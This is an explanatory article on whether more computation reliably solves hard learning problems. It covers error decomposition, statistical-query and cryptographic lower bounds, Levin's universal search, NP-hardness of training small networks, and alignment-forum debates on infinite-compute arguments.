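# Does more computation reliably solve hard learning problems? Scaling, lower bounds and advance guarantees

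## What extra computation can improve, and what a lower bound says

In machine learning, a computer searches for a rule using examples, rather than having a person write the rule as in ordinary programming. Spam filters, translation systems and chatbots are all built this way. A common way to improve the result is to search a larger set of possible rules and use more computation to do it. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied whether this works reliably on hard problems and whether anyone can know in advance that it will.

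Suppose a courier wants to predict how many minutes a delivery takes from its distance, and three past deliveries of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres took 2, 3 and 7 minutes. The *learning problem* is to predict the time of the next delivery. The *function class* is the set of rules the courier considers, here all rules of the form "minutes = w × kilometres", where w is a number. The *loss* measures how wrong a rule is, here as the squared gap between predicted and actual minutes, averaged over the deliveries. The *optimiser* is the procedure that looks for a value of w with low loss. The usual one is *gradient descent*, which computes the slope of the loss at the current w, moves w a short way downhill, and repeats. Starting at 0 with a step size of 0.05, w moves to 0.97, then 1.48, then 1.76, and settles near 2.07, while the loss drops from 20.7 to 0.64.

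A neural network is a much larger function class of the same sort. It consists of many simple units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The optimiser adjusts all the weights at once. The courier's loss has a single valley (it is *convex*), so walking downhill must reach the bottom. A network's loss generally has a more complicated shape, so walking downhill isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest point.

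### Three sources of error

The courier's rule might predict badly because delivery times are not proportional to distance, because three deliveries are a poor sample, or because the optimiser stopped early. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, turned these complaints into an exact sum. Take the loss that a trained function suffers on new inputs and subtract the loss of the best possible predictor. Then

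excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

*Approximation error* is the gap between the best possible predictor and the best function in the class. *Estimation error* is the gap, on new inputs, between that best function and the one in the class that fits the sample best. *Optimisation error* is the further change when the optimiser returns something other than that best fit. It can be negative, since a function that fits the sample a little worse sometimes predicts better.

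Bottou and Bousquet also set out which way each quantity typically moves:

| | Larger function class | More examples | More exact optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | falls | unchanged | unchanged |
| Estimation error | rises | falls | unchanged |
| Optimisation error | left open | left open | falls |
| Computing time | rises | rises | rises |

The courier example illustrates the second row. If the class grows to include every quadratic, the curve 1.5x² − 3.5x + 4 passes exactly through all three points, so the loss on the sample is zero. But it predicts 119 minutes for a 10-kilometre delivery, where the straight-line rule predicts 21.

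The two open entries matter most for the question of scale. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) says that reaching the same optimisation error will probably take more computation with a bigger dataset. There is no general answer for a larger class, because enlarging a neural network can make the search harder or easier.

A more exact optimiser is also not always the best use of extra computation. Bottou and Bousquet compared ordinary gradient descent, which reads the whole dataset before every step, with stochastic gradient descent, which reads one random example per step. Their analysis covers only convex losses and functions that are linear in their parameters. The stochastic method is far worse at finding the exact minimum: its number of steps grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the remaining error on the sample, against log(1/ρ) for the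 ordinary method. But the sample loss is only an estimate of the loss on new inputs, so minimising it very precisely wastes time that could go into reading more examples. The stochastic methods came out best on new inputs "despite being the worst optimization algorithms". Under the slowest statistical rate they consider, halving the excess loss takes somewhat more than four times the computation with ordinary gradient descent, and about twice with the stochastic method.

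### When a larger class can never do worse

We can expect larger searches to give better answers because, under ideal conditions, a larger class of functions never does worse than a smaller class it contains. Suppose that data are unlimited and that the optimiser always finds the function with the lowest loss in the class. The sample loss then equals the true loss, so there is no estimation error, and the perfect optimiser leaves no optimisation error. Only approximation error remains, and it cannot rise when the class grows, because every function in the smaller class is still available.

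The argument is weak even if all its premises are true, because it doesn't show that more computation brings any improvement, or how fast any improvement would come.

The premise about nesting is usually harmless, since a big network can reproduce a smaller one with its spare weights set to zero. The premise about data is harder to satisfy. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical guarantees for a network that estimates an unknown function of d inputs from n noisy examples. Assuming a perfect optimiser, the expected squared error shrinks like n raised to the power −2β/(2β + d), up to logarithmic factors, where β measures how smooth the function is. For β = 1, halving the error takes 64 times as many examples with ten inputs and about 65,000 times as many with thirty.

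The false premise is that the optimiser always finds the best fit. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows why by working out what would follow if it were true. Neural networks of moderate size can represent every function that a computer can calculate quickly, and a moderate number of examples is enough to pick out a good one by its fit. If gradient descent always found the best fit, it could therefore learn all of these functions quickly. Cryptography depends on that being false, because a good cipher is quick to calculate with the key and infeasible to predict without it. The paper also cites a 1992 result by Blum and Rivest that finding the best weights is *NP-hard* even for a network with just two hidden units, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method.

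In practice, though, large networks routinely reach very low training loss. Liang (2022), in *Challenges in Theoretical Analysis of Deep Learning*, recounts an experiment in which Zhang, Bengio and others replaced the labels in a training set with random ones and trained ordinary networks on the result. The networks still reached zero training loss, even though there was nothing to learn. But the class of functions these networks can represent contains many with zero training loss, and some of them perform very badly on new inputs. Liang shows how to build one by adding a second sample of the same kind, with every label flipped, to the training data and training the network until it fits both. The network then fits the original sample perfectly, but nothing in its training favours the original labels over the flipped ones when it predicts on new inputs.

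Real training apparently works because gradient descent tends to find the good functions among the many that fit the data. Abbe and colleagues call this an implicit bias, and it can make gradient descent do better than a procedure that returns an arbitrary best fit. The three-way sum is still arithmetically correct, but for deep networks one can no longer study each term separately and add up the results.

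The separation works well for simpler classes. Liang's example is a linear classifier, which sorts inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. If the true labels come from such a boundary, the training problem is convex, and the error on new inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, whatever the distribution of inputs. This guarantee applies to the trained model. Guarantees for trained neural networks that cover all three errors are much narrower. Jiao and colleagues present them for networks built from parallel subnetworks and trained with a constrained form of gradient descent. They note that analyses of function classes often still assume exact minimisation of the sample loss.

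### How to read a lower bound

A *computational lower bound* is a result showing that every algorithm of a stated kind needs at least a certain amount of computation. Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such a lower bound describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger, so it may be of little use for judging how much a particular problem of a particular size needs.

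*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) uses the planted clique as an example. In a network of n points, a coin flip decides whether each pair is joined. Then k points are chosen at random and every pair among them is joined, forming a clique. The task is to find those k points. When k is below about 2 log₂ n, the network almost certainly does not contain enough information to identify them, so no amount of computation helps. Above that threshold, exhaustive search succeeds, but every known polynomial-time method needs k to be at least around √n. For a million points, the two thresholds are about 40 and (ignoring constant factors) 1,000. Between them, the data contain the answer, but nobody knows how to extract it in reasonable time. Exhaustive search for a clique of 40 points would have about 10¹⁹² sets to try. Computation therefore cannot make up for missing data, although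 more data can sometimes reduce the computation needed.

A problem can be hard in the worst case without being hard in typical cases. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, yet, as Wein points out, an algorithm can quickly find a planted clique if it is large enough. The hardness result rules out only an efficient algorithm that works on *every* network, assuming, as nearly everyone does, that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. The result about neural networks with two hidden units has the same limit. It guarantees that some datasets are hard, but real datasets need not be among them. To show that typical instances are hard, one has to specify the distribution they come from and prove something about it, which is much harder to do.

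**Current lower bounds for problems like planted clique either cover only some algorithms or rest on an unproved assumption.** Nobody can yet prove that such problems defeat all efficient algorithms, because a proof would settle whether P equals NP. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the set for which they can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová (2022) observe in *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* that if the two were equal, anything easy to check would be easy to find, and all modern ciphers would be breakable. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but there is no proof.

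*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) introduced the most useful restriction for machine learning, the *statistical query model*. The learner submits a yes-or-no question about an example, such as "is the distance over 2 kilometres and the time over 5 minutes?", along with a tolerance τ. It gets back a number within τ of the true fraction of examples for which the answer is yes, and never sees an individual example. Kearns wanted algorithms that could cope with mislabelled data, and averages are robust to mislabelling. The model also fits gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is an average over examples, so noisy gradient descent is in effect a long series of statistical queries.

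Lower bounds in the statistical query model do not depend on any unproved assumption. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives a short argument due to Szörényi. Suppose the class contains d functions that are almost uncorrelated with one another, and each query asks how well some function h correlates with the target. The reply may be zero unless the true correlation exceeds the tolerance τ. Because the d functions are nearly uncorrelated, no h can correlate that strongly with many of them, so a reply of zero eliminates at most about 2/τ² candidates. With a trillion candidates and a tolerance of 0.01, each query eliminates at most about 20,000, so the learner needs around 50 million queries.

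*Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) proves a bound of this kind even for the task of predicting about as well as the best single ReLU, a standard network unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs follow a bell curve and the labels may be anything. Unless the queries are extremely precise, the number required grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs to the unit.

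People who train networks have reason to take such results seriously. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016) points out that for several central problems, the bounds closely match the computation required by the best known algorithms of any kind. The standard exception is parity, the problem of telling whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. Statistical query algorithms cannot solve it efficiently, although simple algebra on individual examples does.

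Gradient descent, too, can in principle learn things that statistical queries cannot. Abbe and colleagues found that this depends on b, the number of examples averaged in each step, and on ρ, the rounding error in the gradient. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², where n is the length of the input, gradient descent can learn only what statistical queries can. If b is below 1/(8ρ), it can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. With a rounding error of 1/128, the second condition means batches of fewer than 16 examples. But the imitation requires a network designed for the purpose, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary training can learn more than statistical queries can.

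Lower bounds for other restricted classes of algorithms work similarly. Wein describes bounds against algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, such as counts of edges or triangles. For planted clique, these algorithms fail exactly where the known efficient methods do. He treats such bounds as good evidence of real hardness, but warns against overconfidence and discusses known counterexamples to the general conjecture.

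Lower bounds that rest on an assumption cover every efficient algorithm, but what they rule out depends on what the learner may output. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) distinguishes *proper* learners, which must return a function from the same class as the target, from *improper* learners, which may return any function that is quick to evaluate. Proofs of NP-hardness typically show that it is hard to tell whether any function in the class fits the sample. Such proofs apply to proper learners but not to improper ones, which can fit the sample with a function from outside the class. Kearns mentions classes that are intractable to learn properly but efficiently learnable improperly.

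To rule out improper learning, theorists have had to assume more than P ≠ NP. They usually assume that some cipher is secure, which amounts to assuming that a problem is hard on typical instances. Daniely and colleagues instead assumed that certain kinds of random logical puzzles are hard to refute, an assumption they describe as fairly strong. A bound on proper learning may not apply when a network is enlarged, because the larger network can output functions that the smaller class doesn't contain.

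### Four kinds of advance guarantee

People who ask whether training "will work" may be asking for quite different promises.

The most demanding guarantee is a bound on running time that holds for every instance. Kearns's definition of efficient learning, which he took from Leslie Valiant, includes such a bound. It requires a single algorithm that works for every target function in the class and every distribution of inputs. The algorithm must stop within a stated polynomial time and return a function with error at most ε, except with a small probability δ. The user chooses ε and δ in advance. Computational lower bounds contradict this guarantee more directly than any other, since a single family of bad instances is enough to refute it.

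A weaker guarantee compares the result with the best function in a class. In *agnostic* learning, as Daniely and colleagues define it, the labels may come from anywhere, and the learner's error must be at most ε above that of the best function in the class. If the best function is wrong 30% of the time and ε = 0.01, the learner may be wrong at most 31% of the time. A *regret bound* makes a similar comparison over a sequence of rounds. Guarantees of this type can hold with no assumption about where the data come from, but they don't ensure that any function in the class is good. Lower bounds also limit what efficient methods can guarantee. For flat boundaries, the best efficient method that Daniely and colleagues knew of guaranteed an error within a factor of roughly n/log n of the best, where n is the number of inputs, which guarantees almost nothing when n is a thousand.

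A developer can also forecast the loss of a model too expensive to train twice by training several small models, fitting a curve to their losses, and extending the curve. The best-known examples are the *scaling laws* for language models. Such a forecast can be far more informative than a worst-case theorem because it concerns the actual data and optimiser. But its error bars describe how well the curve fitted the runs already made. They cover the new run only if the pattern continues, and no general theorem about learning guarantees that it will.

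The last option is to check the model after training. This is an advance guarantee only in a weak sense, because the developer promises beforehand only to test the result and reject it if it fails. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Reyzin uses to show how many examples it takes to answer a statistical query, 10,000 fresh examples are enough to estimate a model's error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. This holds regardless of the size of the function class or how the optimiser behaved, but only for inputs drawn from the same source as the test examples. The result also arrives only after the developer has spent the computation on training.

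## Universal search, and why cryptography rules out a general guarantee

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method that can, in principle, solve any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It needs only enough time and a test that recognises a good solution, and its running time is within a constant factor of the best program's. This is the strongest principled case for more computation, because the user doesn't need to know anything about how to solve the problem.

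### Running every program at once

Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side. A program p of |p| bits gets about 2^−|p| of the total time, so each extra bit halves its share. No real computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search* describes the method in phases. In phase k, the computer runs every program p of at most k bits for 2^(k−|p|) steps. In phase 10, for example, an 8-bit program gets 4 steps and a 3-bit program gets 128. If the checker accepts any program's output, the search stops. Otherwise phase 11 begins, with twice as many steps for each program.

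The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another. This makes the shares add up to at most 1, so phase k takes at most 2^k steps. Now suppose that some program p solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It finishes in the first phase where 2^(k−|p|) is at least t. Adding up all the phases to that point gives

total search time ≤ 4 × 2^|p| × t.

A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes by phase 30, after at most about 2 billion steps of searching. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including the fastest, even though nobody knows in advance which one is fastest. The factor 2^|p| stays the same as the problem grows.

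Hardly anyone uses the method because of that factor. Schaul and Schmidhuber point out that the fastest program for a real problem may well need more than 50 bits, and 50 bits already mean a slowdown of about 10¹⁵. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the multiplying factor to 5 by also searching for proofs about how fast programs run. But his method adds a fixed amount of running time, which may be huge.

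In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. Every bit the programming language wastes doubles the search time, so a language that wastes very few bits would make the search much faster. He suspects that human brains have something like such a language built in, since they evolved for jumping in trees and yet manage to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He calls this just a feeling, and the formal question is still open.

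In practice, shrinking the constant requires knowing something about the problem. Schaul and Schmidhuber gave short codes to programs that seemed likely to work. They tried this on 100 logic puzzles, using a language that could express only two existing solvers and their random seeds. By construction, the search was never more than three times slower than the better solver, but it was no longer universal. They say that a more general language unavoidably means a larger slowdown.

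Training data can supply the same kind of knowledge. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove that the largest possible speed-up from past data is 2 raised to the number of bits the data share with the solution. Thirty shared bits could make the search about a billion times faster. Their result assumes there is a checker, as there is for code with unit tests or proofs in a formal language. They acknowledge that most real problems also involve uncertainty that no checker resolves.

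### From fitting the sample to predicting new inputs

A learner can check whether a rule fits the examples, but can't test it on inputs that haven't arrived yet, so learning problems have no perfect checker. The *Occam bound* shows when fitting the examples is good enough.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give a short proof. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad rule matches one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability at most e^(−εm). Programs of |p| bits can express at most 2^|p| rules. The chance that any bad rule among them fits the whole sample is therefore at most 2^|p| × e^(−εm), which is no more than δ when

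m ≥ (|p| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every program of that length that fits them all has an error of at most ε. For a 1,000-bit program and ε = δ = 0.01, about 70,000 examples suffice. A program that short can't memorise 70,000 arbitrary labels, so one that fits them all has probably captured a real pattern.

Levin's search can therefore be used for learning. The computer treats each program as a possible rule and accepts the first one that labels every example correctly. Suppose a 1,000-bit rule labels the whole sample correctly in 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion). The search then ends by phase 1,040. It might accept a program longer than 1,000 bits, because it also favours speed, but the program can't be much longer. About 73,000 examples are enough for the guarantee to apply to every program the search could have accepted.

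So a single fixed procedure can learn every rule that a short program can compute, for any distribution of inputs and to any accuracy chosen in advance. Unlike the argument from larger function classes, this does not assume that gradient descent finds the best fit, because the search tries every short program. But if programs can be 1,000 bits long, there may be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them to try, or about 10³⁰¹. Doubling the length to 2,000 bits roughly doubles the number of examples needed but squares the number of programs.

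### What would follow if P equalled NP

There might be a much faster way to find a short rule than trying them all. We can study what it would take by replacing programs with *Boolean circuits*, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Any function that a computer can calculate quickly has a circuit of moderate size. The problem is then to decide whether some circuit with at most s gates labels every example in the sample correctly. This problem is in NP, because we can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it on the examples.

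If P equalled NP, a computer could therefore answer the question quickly. It could try s = 1, 2, 3 and so on to find the smallest size that works, then work out the circuit bit by bit. It would check whether any fitting circuit has a description starting with 0, fix the first bit accordingly, and move on to the second. A circuit with 1,000 gates and 100 inputs takes about 24,000 bits to describe, so this would take about 24,000 more checks. By the Occam bound, about 1.7 million examples would be enough for ε = δ = 0.01. This method would learn every small circuit in polynomial time under every distribution of inputs, which is the most demanding kind of general guarantee.

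Levin's search is at most a constant factor slower than any other method of finding a fitting circuit. If a polynomial-time method exists, Levin's search is therefore already one, though the constant could be so large that the search is useless in practice.

A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't by itself rule out a general guarantee. Goldberg and colleagues describe a possible world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on almost all typical inputs. In that world, efficient learners would also exist for all small circuits, at least when some efficient process generates the inputs.

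### A learner that would break ciphers

A cryptographic assumption does rule out a general guarantee. Anyone who has the secret key of a *pseudorandom function* can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the function from a truly random one, whose outputs are independent coin flips, even if the algorithm can choose inputs and see the outputs. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build pseudorandom functions from simpler cryptographic parts. Later work showed that they exist if *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

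Suppose that someone had an efficient learner that reached at least 51% accuracy on every small circuit, where guessing gives 50%. They could use it to test a black box that contains either a pseudorandom function or a truly random one:

1. Feed random inputs to the box and give the learner the resulting labelled examples.
2. Ask the learner to predict the labels of 100,000 new random inputs.
3. Get the true labels from the box and count how many predictions were right.

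If the box contains a pseudorandom function, a small circuit with the key built in computes it, so the learner should get about 51% right or better. If the box contains a truly random function, the new labels are coin flips unrelated to the training examples, so no learner's expected score can exceed 50%. With 100,000 inputs, chance typically moves the score by only about 0.16 percentage points, so the test reliably distinguishes the two cases. But by definition no efficient algorithm can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a truly random one, so the learner cannot exist if pseudorandom functions do.

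Leslie Valiant drew this conclusion in 1984, in the paper that introduced the previous section's definition of efficient learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that it holds even under conditions that favour the learner, where the inputs are uniformly random and the learner may ask for the label of any input it likes. Because the test uses only the learner's predictions, the result also covers improper learning, every optimiser, and neural networks of any polynomial size.

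These functions can also look simple. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers a single artificial neuron that repeatedly appends its output to its input. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can learn all such neurons from their inputs and final answers alone.

All of this is consistent with the success of machine learning in practice. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the guarantee cryptography rules out would have to cover unrestricted circuits. Nobody has shown that today's learning algorithms satisfy such a guarantee or break standard ciphers.

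Guarantees are still possible for narrower classes, such as the flat boundaries in the previous section. Goldberg and colleagues explain how to extend that guarantee to curved boundaries by adding products of up to d inputs as extra inputs. The method covers richer classes, such as decision trees, but the computation required rises steeply with d. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, d = 3 gives 166,751 terms, and d = 10 gives about 19 trillion.

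Different training data can sometimes help where more computation can't. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that if one-way functions exist, there are classes that an efficient algorithm can learn for a given test distribution only by training on examples from a different distribution.

### The price of a 128-bit key

Suppose a learner knows everything about a pseudorandom function except its 128-bit key. Each wrong key should match any given label about half the time, so about 135 examples contain enough information to identify the right key with 99% confidence.

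Finding the key by brute force means searching about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. At 10¹⁸ trials a second, trying them all would take about 10¹³ years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster could handle a key only 10 bits longer in the same time. Unless a faster attack exists, Levin's search would take even longer, because it would have to find the cipher's design as well as the key.

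With enough computation, the learner solves this problem perfectly. But after any feasible amount of search, its predictions are almost no better than random guesses, so a developer tracking its accuracy would see no sign of progress.

The 10¹³ years is the time the crudest attack would take, and nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible. The definition of a pseudorandom function requires only that the time needed for an attack grow faster than any polynomial in the key length. People trust particular ciphers, including those based on *learning with errors* (a problem about noisy linear equations), because many attempts to break them have failed.

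### What unlimited computation shows

Some researchers deliberately ignore how much computation a method needs. In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020), John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, does this to identify the hard parts of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He argues that computation and data are both growing rapidly, so we can treat a problem as easy if more of them would solve it. With unlimited amounts of both, we basically know how to get the best possible predictions, for instance by approximating *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The hard parts of alignment are then those that would remain even with a perfect predictor.

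This is a reasonable way to sort problems, and Wentworth says that he doesn't expect anyone to run such algorithms. But it doesn't show that prediction takes little computation, since unlimited computation would also break the 128-bit key. Even if the available computation doubled every year, exhaustive search could cover programs only one bit longer each year. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes that if one-way functions exist, there is no efficient universal predictor, even one that is allowed a constant rate of error. The paper proves a similar result for quantum computers that make predictions about quantum states, under a quantum version of the assumption.

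A commenter, John_Maxwell, objected that some failures might appear only with unlimited computation, such as a suspected flaw in Solomonoff induction. Wentworth replied that removing a constraint can't make a problem harder, because every solution to the original problem still works, and that one can avoid using Solomonoff induction if it causes trouble.

Nate Soares had already had a similar argument with his readers over *MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015), which defends the methods of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post became part of a wider dispute over whether theory should come before practical AI design. It separates problems that we could solve by brute force from those that we couldn't solve even with a computer the size of Jupiter. One example of the second kind is building a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. A brute-force predictor could forecast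 what the machine's sensors will report, but nobody knows how to get the locations of the carbon atoms from it.

*MIRI's Approach* uses chess as its example of the first kind of problem. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could play perfectly by searching every line of play. By the post's count, Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years later. Soares argued that the perfect method supplied concepts that practical programs needed, such as the game tree. But those programs also depended on heuristics and approximations that the perfect method does not use, so decades of work may remain after someone learns how to solve a problem by brute force.

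In the comments, jacob_cannell suggested that lots of computing power might make a problem *harder*. A powerful machine would try to predict the distant future, and the number of possible futures would grow exponentially, making it almost impossible to tell which were good. Soares answered that "you can always just... not use it", so at worst the extra power doesn't help. Kaj_Sotala granted that the problem might not literally get harder, but thought that assuming unlimited power could lead researchers to look for solutions in the wrong place. Cannell then explained that he had meant the difficulty of finding the right algorithm. Someone who wants to simulate an infinite universe, for example, needs a method for which the amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the universe, and thinking about enormous computers distracts from finding it.

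Soares is right that having more computation available can't make the best achievable result worse, but this assumes that someone knows when to leave the extra computation unused. A training procedure that always uses all the computation it has can produce worse predictions when given more, as happened in the courier example when the class grew to include every quadratic.

Achille and Soatto give a reason to take Sotala's concern seriously for trained systems too. If a checker is available and time isn't counted, a model can solve every task by brute force without learning anything that would help with the next one. Its accuracy would still look excellent on a graph of performance against size. They therefore recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation.

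## Training small neural networks: when a larger network makes the search easier

Cryptography rules out an efficient method that learns every small circuit. Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, showed that even a network with only three units can be hard to train. However, the same data can become easy to fit with a larger network.

### A three-unit network

Blum and Rivest studied a network with n yes-or-no inputs, two hidden units that read all the inputs, and an output unit that reads the two hidden units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and gives one of two outputs, depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. Given a list of labelled examples, the problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network label every example correctly. They proved that this problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP.

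The proof disguises another NP-complete problem as training data. Suppose a teacher has to split a class into two teams so that no group of friends ends up entirely on one team. Each pupil gets one input, and the training data consist of:

- the input with every bit off, with the label +
- for each pupil, the input with only that pupil's bit on, with the label −
- for each group of friends, the input with exactly the members' bits on, with the label +

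Each hidden unit divides the inputs with a flat boundary. A few extra examples force the network to output + only for inputs on the same side of both boundaries as the all-off input. Each pupil's example is labelled −, so it must lie across at least one boundary from the all-off input, and that boundary determines the pupil's team. If the examples for every member of a group lay across the same boundary, the group's example would too, because its weighted sum is the sum of theirs. But the group's example is labelled +, so the members can't all be on one team. Weights that fit the data therefore solve the teacher's problem, and any valid split gives weights that fit.

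The theorem is about fitting arbitrary data exactly with this one network. It doesn't show how well a fitted network predicts new inputs, or whether a different network could fit the same data easily. Accepting some mistakes doesn't necessarily make fitting easier. Blum and Rivest cite an earlier result by Judd that, for larger and less regular networks, even getting two-thirds of the examples right is NP-complete.

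They also left open what happens with smoother units. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) shows that the answer depends partly on how precisely the computer stores numbers. If the weights can be any real numbers, exact training with just one hidden layer is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution. Theorists believe this is harder than any problem in NP. If the weights have a limited number of digits, exact training of ReLU networks is NP-complete at any depth, as it is for the three-unit network.

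Deep networks whose units square their input are harder to train. Each squaring doubles the number of digits, so 50 layers could turn one digit into about 10¹⁵ digits, and a computer can't check a proposed set of weights by running the network. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that training such networks is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, although their proof uses an unusual loss function. Rounding each unit's output to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, makes the problem NP-complete again.

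### How a larger network escapes

The teacher's data are easy to fit with more hidden units. With yes-or-no inputs, a flat boundary can separate any one example from all the others. A network can therefore use one hidden unit to separate each negative example from the rest, and we can write down the weights without any search.

Blum and Rivest give a less wasteful example. In one version of the three-unit network, the output unit checks whether exactly one hidden unit is on. Training this version is also NP-complete if inputs may take three values. But a single unit can fit any data that this network can fit if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. With 100 inputs, it would receive about 5,000 numbers, and linear programming would find its weights in polynomial time.

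A larger network can still be hard to train on other data. Blum and Rivest also proved that training is NP-complete for networks with k hidden units, where k can be as large as any fixed power of n, if the output unit must answer + only when all the hidden units are on. The hard training sets must contain more than k examples labeled −, since otherwise the network could use a separate hidden unit to cut off each one.

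Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, give a similar argument for ordinary smooth units. They choose the weights of the hidden units at random and keep them fixed. The hidden units turn each example into a list of numbers. If there are at least as many hidden units as examples, these lists will almost always be *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Whatever the labels, some choice of output weights then produces them, and finding that choice is a convex problem like the courier's. Livni and colleagues say that networks this large would overfit in any reasonable setting, but they take the argument as a hint that training becomes gradually easier as networks grow.

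They tested this on a problem whose solution they knew. They drew random inputs of 150 numbers each and labelled them with a random network that had 60 hidden ReLUs. Then they used stochastic gradient descent to train new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden units on these examples. All four could represent the original network exactly, but the larger ones converged much faster.

The paper gives the errors only as a graph, for a single size of target, so it provides no rule for how much larger the network should be. It also doesn't show how much computation the extra units save. One step with 480 units takes about eight times as much arithmetic as one with 60, so the larger network saves computation only if it needs less than an eighth as many steps.

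Livni and colleagues proved how many extra units are enough for networks whose hidden units square their weighted sums. Their algorithm adds units one at a time, choosing each with a standard matrix calculation. About 2βk²/ε units are enough to bring the training loss within ε of that of the best k-unit network, where β measures how sharply the loss curves. With β = 1, about 2,000 units are enough to come within 0.1 of the best 10-unit network. In a test on detecting pedestrians in images, the algorithm did slightly better than stochastic gradient descent and ran much faster, with 40 hidden units for both.

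### Where gradient descent stops

Ordinary training adjusts the hidden units too, and it stops when no small step lowers the loss. For functions in general, even reaching such a point can take a long time. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) studies the search for a *KKT point* of a smooth function of just two variables, each between 0 and 1. At a KKT point, either the slope is zero or the edge of the square blocks every downhill direction.

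Such a KKT point always exists, so the only difficulty is finding it. Fearnley and colleagues proved that this is among the hardest problems that belong to both PLS and PPAD. PLS contains problems that repeated small improvements eventually solve. PPAD contains problems whose solutions exist for the same reason that stirring a glass of water must leave some point where it started. A fast method for finding KKT points would therefore give fast methods for every problem that belongs to both classes.

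Here "fast" means that the running time grows only modestly with the number of digits of precision. Nautilus reports that doubling the precision might mean running gradient descent four times as long, so each extra decimal digit would multiply the time by 100. This slowdown matters in numerical analysis, but machine learning rarely needs such precise answers. The theorem also covers arbitrary smooth functions, and the losses of neural networks may be easier. A bigger worry for training is that gradient descent might stop at a point where the loss is still high.

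*A Deep Learning Theory*, from Microsoft Research, describes a proof that stochastic gradient descent trains very wide networks to the lowest possible training loss in polynomial time. The proof covers several standard architectures. It assumes that no training example appears twice and that the number of parameters is at least some polynomial in the number of examples.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that in such a network, the slope is steep wherever the loss is high, so training can't get stuck. The argument about random hidden units suggests why. With squared loss, the slope for the output weights is the sum, over all examples, of each example's list of hidden outputs multiplied by its error. If the lists are linearly independent, the sum is zero only when every error is zero. The second step shows that extra width makes the loss smooth enough for a downhill step to reduce it.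 Otherwise, the kinks in a ReLU network's loss could make the step overshoot and increase the loss.

These proofs may assume far more width than people use. Even if the polynomial were only the square of the number of examples, 50,000 images would require 2.5 billion parameters. In practice, networks with fewer than 2 million parameters can fit that many images. The guarantee also covers only the training loss. When Microsoft Research published its account, the team's companion theory of performance on new inputs covered only networks with fewer than four layers.

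### A richer class that gradient descent can use

In Livni and colleagues' experiment, the smallest network could already represent the target, and the extra units only made it easier to find. In other cases, the smaller class contains no good answer of a practical size, but gradient descent can quickly find one in a richer class. Safran and Lee (2022), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, proved this for a target that is 1 within a certain distance of the centre, between 1 and 2, and 0 elsewhere.

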